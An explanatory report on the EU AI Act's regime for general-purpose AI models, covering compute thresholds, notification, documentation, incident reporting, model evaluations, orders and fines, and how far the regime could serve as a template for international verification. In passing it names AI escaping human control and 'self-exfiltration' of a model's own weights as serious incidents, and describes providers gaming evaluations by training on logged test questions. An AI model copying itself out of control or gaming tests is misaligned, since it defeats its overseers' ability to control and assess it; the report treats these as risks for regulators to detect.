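# The EU AI Act's general-purpose model regime as a template for international AI verification

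## What is the EU regime for general-purpose AI models, and what is it proposed as a template for?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns the large language models on which such products are built, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. A company trains one of these models once, and it is then used in many products. The first draft of the law, from 2021, did not include this chapter. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Council and the Parliament, added it later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi traces the decision to the launch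 of ChatGPT in 2022.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had formal powers to enforce Chapter V of the AI Act. Bertuzzi describes the Commission as the world's most prominent AI regulator, partly because other jurisdictions have preferred to wait and see. Several governments want an international body to check compliance with rules on frontier AI, the most capable current models. The Commission is a natural template to consider because it already has a rulebook, staff and legal powers over the companies that develop these models. How well the template fits depends on which part of the regime is used and how closely supervising a company resembles checking a state.

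### Models, providers and the AI Office

The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. Borderline cases are hard to judge by this definition because nobody can list every task. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use a threshold for training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

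A developer typically spends about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on a large amount of data. Training compute is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold reflects both, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, so a model's actual capabilities override the threshold when the two conflict. For example, the definition excludes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, and it would include a smaller model that turned out to be widely capable.

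The threshold for a model with systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that any general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models on other criteria. These risks are large-scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples incidents with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and damage to their fundamental rights. Companies behind such models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

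The higher threshold is already becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold fairly quickly through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. States that wrote the same number into a treaty would have to negotiate every change, unless they had agreed on a faster amendment procedure beforehand.

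The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not customers pay. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer in California or Hangzhou is therefore a provider if it offers its model to European customers, but generally not if it sells only elsewhere. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some duties begin before release, however. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will be among the most advanced. Even this duty applies only to developers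 that intend to place the model on the EU market.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers. It has no separate legal personality in the Act, which uses "AI Office" to mean the Commission. It had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it. National authorities enforce the Act for many AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive competence for general-purpose models, so their providers answer to one regulator rather than 27.

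### The Act, the Code and the guidelines

The AI Act is legally binding, but its duties are general. For example, the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks does not specify which tests to run. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to fill that gap. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers, while Safety and Security is relevant only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate, so a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by showing that it follows the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must demonstrate compliance another way.

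The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose absence matters more for an international scheme than for a European one.

Signing a code of practice gives a company limited legal protection. Under EU product law, a company that meets a "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must start from the assumption that it complies. Only these standards, which the European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, carry that presumption. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*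 (2026), which amended the Act this summer, confirms in its preamble that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. It also removed the Commission's power to approve codes by a formal legal act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out its view of which models the Act covers, who counts as a provider, and when a model has reached the market. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that takes another view should expect to have to defend it.

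### The dates

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office could not formally enforce them, and it relied on receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement was due to start. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. But the amended Articles 111 and 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, keep all three dates for models, and the law firm WSGR read the Omnibus the same way in a client note of 3 August. The 2027 deadline probably matters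 less than it seems to, because new generations of models arrive every few months and most models that still benefit from the deadline are no longer near the frontier.

### What verification is for

Verifying an international agreement means checking, without relying on trust, whether a party complies with it. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other side's inspectors visited those places, counted the missiles, and watched their destruction.

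Before accepting limits, states that distrust each other want to know whether violations would be detected. Suppose two governments would both rather limit model training to some level than race. Each still fears that it will stop while its rival carries on in secret. A promise does not remove that fear, because a rival that planned to cheat would make the same promise. A good chance of detecting a violation early, while the state that stopped could still catch up, can remove it, because cheating then gains little and honest restraint becomes less dangerous. Both the probability of detection and the time between detection and the point at which the violator benefits therefore matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, includes both in its stated objective: the timely detection of diversion, and deterrence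 through the risk of early detection.

A state that intends to comply has reason to want inspectors, because without them it cannot prove that it is complying. It also has reason to limit their access, because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see military or commercial secrets. Much of the bargaining over any verification scheme is about how much access to allow.

The EU imposed the AI Act through legislation rather than a bargain of this kind, and companies that wanted to sell in the EU had to comply. The EU did not have to persuade providers to accept limits by assuring them that their competitors would comply too.

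### What "template" can mean

Someone who proposes the EU regime as a template may mean the duties it places on developers. Governments could agree that each will require its own developers to do roughly what Chapter V requires: document their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and guard against theft. These duties are the easiest part of the regime to export because they need no new institution and companies that sell in Europe already have to meet them. They would need some redrafting, however, because most of them depend on a model being placed on the EU market, and even the legal definition of systemic risk refers to a "significant impact on the Union market". A model that a laboratory trains and keeps to itself could be just as dangerous. To cover such models, an agreement would have to tie the duties to something else, such as the training run or the data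 centre.

The proposal may instead be to copy the regulator's powers. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model in order to test it, require changes, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would be easy to write into a treaty, but companies take them seriously because they earn revenue in Europe and courts will uphold the fines. A body with the same powers but no market or courts to back them could only make requests. EU power is also limited geographically. This summer the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office a right to enter business premises when supervising certain AI systems, though not when supervising models. That right covers only premises in the Union, and most of the leading developers train their models elsewhere.

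The third possible template is the institution itself, a single central body above national governments with sole authority over the most capable models. The EU's starting position is very unusual because its member states had agreed, long before the AI Act, to a common legislature whose laws bind them and a common court that has the last word on what those laws mean. The EU could set up the AI Office inside that structure, but no such structure exists above the United States and China. States can still create a central inspectorate by treaty, as they did with the IAEA, but it will have only the powers they grant it. And although the Commission sits above the member states, its job under Chapter V is to supervise providers. A public authority can be a provider if it places a model on the market, but the AI Office's task does not include looking for secret government programmes that never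 do so.

Governments could adopt some parts of the regime without the others. They might copy the duties into their own laws and leave enforcement to their own regulators, with no body above them. An outside inspector would then check whether the governments enforce those duties. Or they might want a strong central inspectorate that enforces a single limit, such as a cap on training compute, and does not check copyright policies or documentation forms. An international body with no power to levy fines might also find the AI Office's methods of testing models useful.

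The same distinctions apply to the evidence. The fact that 21 companies signed the whole Code is some evidence that developers can tolerate the duties, but hardly any evidence that a government would let foreign inspectors into a data centre. If the AI Office turns out to be short of staff, that is evidence against the institution as the EU has built it, not against the duties.

The table compares supervision under Chapter V with verification as arms-control treaties have usually arranged it.

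| | EU supervision of model providers | Verification of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is under scrutiny | Providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they have their seat | States that have joined the treaty and, through them, the companies and laboratories on their territory |
| Source of authority | EU law, which applies without the provider's consent; the Court of Justice interprets it | The consent of each state, which can stay out and can usually withdraw |
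| What the checks cover | The provider's documents, its handling of risk, and the model itself | Whether the state's declaration is correct, and whether it has left anything out |
| What follows a breach | The Commission can order changes, impose a fine, or have the model taken off the EU market | Inspectors report to the treaty's members, who decide on a response: pressure, sanctions, or giving up the limits themselves |

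## What must model providers tell the regulator?

The AI Office learns about a new model mainly from the company developing it. The company must send some information unprompted, keep some ready in case the Office asks, and publish the rest. For the most capable models, the company must send its first message before training begins.

### Classification and notification

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*).

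The Commission can also designate a model below that compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of business users in the EU. In practice, the Commission would use designation to reach a developer that gets frontier performance from much less compute.

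A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so they usually know in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. An international body that policed a cap on training would need notice just as early, because enforcing the cap after the run has finished would do little good.

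A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the company. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets.

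The number of notifications could become a problem. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. Their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold or find a quick way to exempt models that are no longer near the frontier.

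### A worked example

The guidelines offer an approximation for language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the threshold, so a developer planning such a model must notify the Commission. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for the presumption. It would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

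The approximation suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these, P is roughly the number used per token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, its compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply to it either.

Developers may instead estimate compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip, and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If 20,000 of them run at half that speed for 42 days, they also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

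The provider supplies both inputs to the first formula and all four to the second. A provider that wanted to hide the larger model could declare 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The first formula would then give 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the AI Office could not tell from the declared numbers that the token count was false.

The guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, so a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25. The EU can tolerate this error because its threshold only determines which companies have extra duties. It would be a bigger problem for a treaty that capped training compute, because each government would suspect the others of using the full margin.

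### Compute spent after initial training

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of the main training run through every later change its provider makes, so the total keeps growing. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model on feedback about the model's own attempts at tasks. It also includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold after another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of such work, a little under 60 percent of what its initial training took. Its developer must therefore keep counting and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold.

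When providers count training compute, they may leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers. They may also leave out the compute used to train a larger parent model when they use it to train a smaller one (distillation). This exclusion weakens the 10^25 FLOP threshold because distillation can pass on much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a very capable distilled model may fall well below the threshold.

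Other companies often modify a model after its release. The guidelines treat such a company as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must have used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

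A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the one-third threshold must send its own notification, although its documentation need only cover the modification. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large. Smaller ones can still matter for safety, because a company can remove much of a model's safety training with very little compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that makes a smaller modification as a provider, but it would have to learn about the change without a notification.

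### Technical documentation and the EU representative

Every provider must draw up technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. Annex XI sets the minimum content, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, the origin of the data, the training compute and time, and the energy consumed. Providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed account of their evaluations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

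Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep documentation on their models ready to give to the AI Office and national authorities "upon request", but they do not have to file it otherwise. They must also give separate documentation to companies that build products on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters publicly available, are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

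Article 53 also lets the Commission prescribe how providers measure compute and energy, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The documentation makes lying somewhat harder. To keep its figures consistent, the developer that declared 4 trillion tokens would also have to cut its stated training time from 42 days to about 11 and reduce its energy figure to match. But a careful company could do this, because it supplies every number itself.

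A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Article 54 requires a written mandate, and the representative must check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market, and respond to the AI Office. This gives the Office a contact within reach of EU law even if the developer is in California or Hangzhou. A representative that believes its client is breaking the rules must end the mandate and tell the Office why, so it could warn the Office of violations, though it probably knows only what the client chooses to show it. Free and open-source models are also exempt from this requirement unless they have systemic risk.

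### Risk assessments and incident reports

Article 55, as reproduced on RGPD's *Article 55* page, places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must run state-of-the-art tests and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The risks they must assess include those that arise during development, before anyone outside the company can use the model. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

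This last duty is the only one in Article 55 that requires a provider to send information unprompted. The article doesn't set a deadline in days or require providers to submit their risk assessments before release. The Code of Practice adds both requirements for providers that signed its safety and security chapter.

Signatories must write a safety and security framework, which explains how the company manages systemic risk across its models. It divides risks into tiers and states which safeguards the company will need when a model reaches each tier. It also estimates when the company will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. A regulator can use these forecasts to prepare its own tests, and an international body could compare them across companies to see how fast frontier models are advancing. But the forecasts are each company's own predictions, based on tiers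 the company defined.

The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing it on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It must review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or staff are not following it.

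The model report covers a single model, and signatories must submit it to the AI Office before they place that model on the market, according to the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI (2025). The report describes the model, the risks the company found, and how the company addressed them. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that the report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave. The AI Office can then compare the model's actual behaviour with this specification.

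The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and the company can release the model without waiting for an answer. A treaty that required governments to authorise large training runs would need a different procedure, with a deadline for the inspectors' decision and a rule for what happens if they miss it.

The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. They run from when the company learns of the incident and of its model's possible involvement.

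| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Companies must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports must cover what happened and when, who suffered harm, how the model was involved, and the root cause. The Commission has published a template for them. To find incidents, companies must monitor news reports and research papers, and give users a clear way to contact them. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident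 reporting under the EU AI Act*. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers would have good reason to argue that an event was not serious enough to report.

The European Commission also counts "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control, as a serious incident. Other governments would want to know about this quickly, and about ordinary theft too, since the thief could be a rival state. However, a company can only report a theft it has noticed.

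### Information from other people

The AI Office has opened three channels for reports about possible breaches. One is for companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model. Article 89 gives them a right to lodge a complaint, as long as they give reasons for it. They can easily tell when a provider has not given them the documentation they are entitled to, but they see much less of how it trains and tests its models. They also depend on the provider for their own product, which gives them a reason not to complain.

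People who work with providers of AI systems or models can use the whistleblower tool. An employee might know the true number of training tokens, or that the company left a worrying test result out of its report. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for an anonymous channel of this kind in July 2025 because they considered existing legal protections too limited. EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but many employees of the leading developers work outside the EU. An engineer in California who was fired for reporting to Brussels would probably have to rely on American law.

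Anyone can use the complaint tool, but only to report AI systems that the AI Office supervises. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the tool covers most systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The public can therefore complain about many chatbots, but not about a model on its own.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must explain its reasons and can include information it gathered on its own initiative. An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers but does not oblige it to act.

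Outside experts on the Act's scientific panel are perhaps the most likely to alert the Commission that a distilled model deserves designation, because they can test a released model without its developer's help. They can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself. Panel members cannot demand answers from a company, but they can ask the Commission to do so.

### The formal request for information

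The AI Office describes informal technical compliance dialogues as its preferred first tool and may turn to its formal powers if they do not resolve its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). One of those powers, under Article 91, allows the Commission to request the documentation that the provider already had to prepare and any further information needed to assess compliance.

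According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the possible fines. The article does not specify how long the deadline should be. The provider or its EU representative must answer. Lawyers can reply for a company, but it remains fully responsible for any errors.

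Companies that have not signed the Code should expect more of these requests. The guidelines explain that the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply and will usually need more detail from them. The guidelines also suggest that they compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the differences.

Giving the regulator a wrong answer is itself a breach. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failing to answer, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", alongside violations of the main duties, with the same maximum fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover for these failures, but Article 101 contains no such reduction. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but not that the model was dangerous. A developer that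 repeated its false figure of 4 trillion tokens in reply to a request could be fined for that answer alone, even if the error came from carelessness.

The Commission can send an Article 91 request only to the provider of the model concerned. It cannot use the article to ask a cloud company how many chips it rented to that provider, or a power company how much electricity the data centre used. If a provider gives a false but consistent account of its training run, the AI Office will probably find out only if an insider reveals it or test results do not fit the declared numbers.

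## How can the regulator test a model, order changes and impose fines?

If a provider's documents and answers do not settle a concern, the AI Office can test the model itself, and the Commission can require changes and fine the provider. The usual order is informal talks, a structured dialogue, an evaluation, measures and then a fine. The Commission can skip steps. For example, it could fine a provider for a false answer without testing its model.

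### Informal talks and structured dialogue

The AI Office still starts with technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission expects, if anything, to intensify them now that it has formal powers. For companies that signed the Code of Practice, the Commission will concentrate on whether they follow it, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). For instance, the AI Office might ask a signatory to explain why it released a model without a safeguard that its own framework called for. The talks are voluntary, and refusing to take part is not among the grounds for a fine listed in Article 101.

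The AI Office can start a formal structured dialogue with a company at two points. Before requesting access to a model, it can ask about the company's internal tests and safeguards, and the answers may make an evaluation unnecessary or show the testers where to look. Before the Commission requests changes, the company can use a dialogue to propose its own remedy. The AI Office does not have to hold either dialogue, so a company cannot delay an evaluation by insisting on one.

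### Testing the model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, though it needs neither an alert nor an earlier request for information to do so. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's consent.

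Article 92 allows the Commission to request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. Testers could use an API to check whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but they would normally see only what a customer sees, including the effect of any filters around the model.

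The European Commission's procedural rules for models, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow much deeper access. This can cover the model's weights (its parameters), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can include everything the provider's own employees can use. With the weights, testers could retrain a copy to find out how easily a thief could remove its safety training. The Commission sets the conditions of access, so it could have testers work on the provider's computers instead of taking the weights to Brussels.

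The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and a time limit. It can also set minimum speeds, since a provider could otherwise obstruct an evaluation with a very slow connection. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, because a provider that recorded the test questions could train its model to handle them well without fixing the underlying problem.

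A business association, AI & Partners, objected to the employee-level access when the Commission published a draft in March, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It argued that the standard would vary between providers and that companies could not contest the terms before complying. The final rules kept this level of access but require it to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. They contain no separate procedure for contesting the terms, although a provider can ask for more time or go to court. Under the EU treaties, a court challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision.

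Even with full access to a model, the regulator could not check all of the provider's claims. The developer in the earlier example trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens but declared only 4 trillion. Testers with the weights could count the parameters but not the training tokens, because weights contain no record of how many tokens the model processed. Unusually strong test results might make the testers suspicious, but better data or training methods could also explain those results. Employees may have access to training logs that would settle the matter, but Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and it is unclear whether that includes the logs. Even if it does, the logs would be the company's own records, so an international body that enforced a cap on training compute would also need evidence from the data centre.

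The AI Office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly and find other experts through an open call. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. A stricter rule might leave very few candidates, because many people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

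Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The provider can give reasons for objecting to an expert, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

### No right to enter premises

Article 92 does not give the AI Office a right to enter a provider's premises. Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act also gives the Commission no direct power to interview people or take statements when it supervises models. The Commission has these powers under two other EU laws on technology companies, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. *What to expect during dawn raids under the DMA, the DSA* (Kuipers, King and colleagues, 2024) explains that under these laws officials can enter a company's offices, copy its records, seal rooms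 and demand explanations of its algorithms.

If a model provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it but cannot send officials to collect what they need. The threat of a fine may be enough to make a company cooperate if it wants to sell in Europe and protect its reputation. But being unable to send officials would be a serious weakness in an international inspectorate, because a right to test the models they are given does not help inspectors find models that developers keep secret.

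### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, for example by completing its technical documentation or appointing an EU representative. It can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, perhaps by adding a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks. It can also make the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The term in Article 93 for these measures is "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them.

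The Commission's power to order compliance under Article 93 does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. If a provider skipped its risk assessment, Article 93 would give the Commission no obvious way to order one. The Commission could fine the provider for the breach, or evaluate the model and require mitigation if the results raised serious enough concern. States that copy Article 93 into a treaty should extend compliance orders to the safety duties in Article 55.

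A restriction might limit a model to approved business customers. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. The difference is small when customers use a model over the internet, because the provider can cut them all off at once. If anyone can download the weights, the provider can take down the files but cannot retrieve the copies. Article 93 applies to providers, not to everyone who holds a copy. For downloadable models, a regulator has to act before release if it wants to prevent harm.

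Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and if it has made an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. It therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule. A provider might also challenge the power itself, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The provider could argue that only the EU's lawmakers could create such a power, and that the Commission could not do so through procedural rules.

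### Binding commitments

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue under Article 93. For example, if an evaluation finds that a model can help amateurs break into company networks, the provider might offer to strengthen its filters within a month and check the identity of customers who use the model for security research. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make these commitments binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

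A provider's voluntary commitments can reduce a risk sooner than a contested order can, and the provider usually knows best which changes will work. But the Commission might accept a weak offer to close a difficult case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, if its decision rested on incomplete or false information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. It is less clear whether the Commission can also fine a provider for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", but a provider could argue that a commitment it volunteered was not requested.

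### Fines

The Commission can impose a fine for a breach of the Act's duties, for failing to answer a request properly, for refusing access to a model, or for ignoring a measure. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all of them:

Maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

Turnover means the company's total revenue in the preceding financial year, not just its revenue from AI or from Europe. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3 percent, or €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, which is 7.5 percent of its turnover. The 3 percent and €15 million limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

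A start-up that had raised billions but earned only €200 million would also face a maximum fine of €15 million, which might be a small part of its training budget. An order to withdraw its model could hurt it more if it wanted European customers.

The lower maximum that Christoph gives for refusing information or access, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, comes from Article 99(5), not Article 101. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that Article 99(5) covers misleading information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €200 million under Article 99(5) but is €600 million under Article 101. A lower maximum for refusing access would have made evaluations less useful, because a provider with a serious breach to hide could have saved money by keeping the testers out.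 Even with the higher maximum, a provider might prefer a fine to handing over its weights.

These are upper limits. The Commission must set a proportionate fine, considering the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The European Commission says it must also take account of commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Signatories may therefore receive a smaller fine, though Article 101 does not specify a discount.

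### Stronger powers over some AI systems

The amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, gave the AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises than it has over models. A company that develops a model and sells its own chatbot may therefore face both sets of powers.

| | Models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Entering premises | No right of entry | Business premises in the EU, with a judge's permission where national law requires it |
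| Questioning staff | No direct power to interview | Inspectors can ask for explanations and record the answers |
| Daily penalties | Article 101 creates no clear power to impose them | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Breaking a binding commitment | The Commission can reopen the case | The AI Office can reopen the case and impose a fine |
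| Detailed procedural rules | In force | Still a draft in November 2026 |

*Article 75c* of the amended Act allows daily penalties, which keep pressure on a company for as long as it refuses to cooperate. If the limit refers to average daily turnover, as seems likely, the company with €20 billion in annual turnover would pay up to about €2.7 million a day. A one-off fine gives a company little further reason to cooperate once it has paid, unless it expects another.

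The AI Office might be able to use its inspection powers over a chatbot to learn about the underlying model. The amending law allows inspectors' findings to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include supervising models. But the inspection would have to concern the chatbot's own compliance, and a court might object if the AI Office used it as a pretext for investigating the model.

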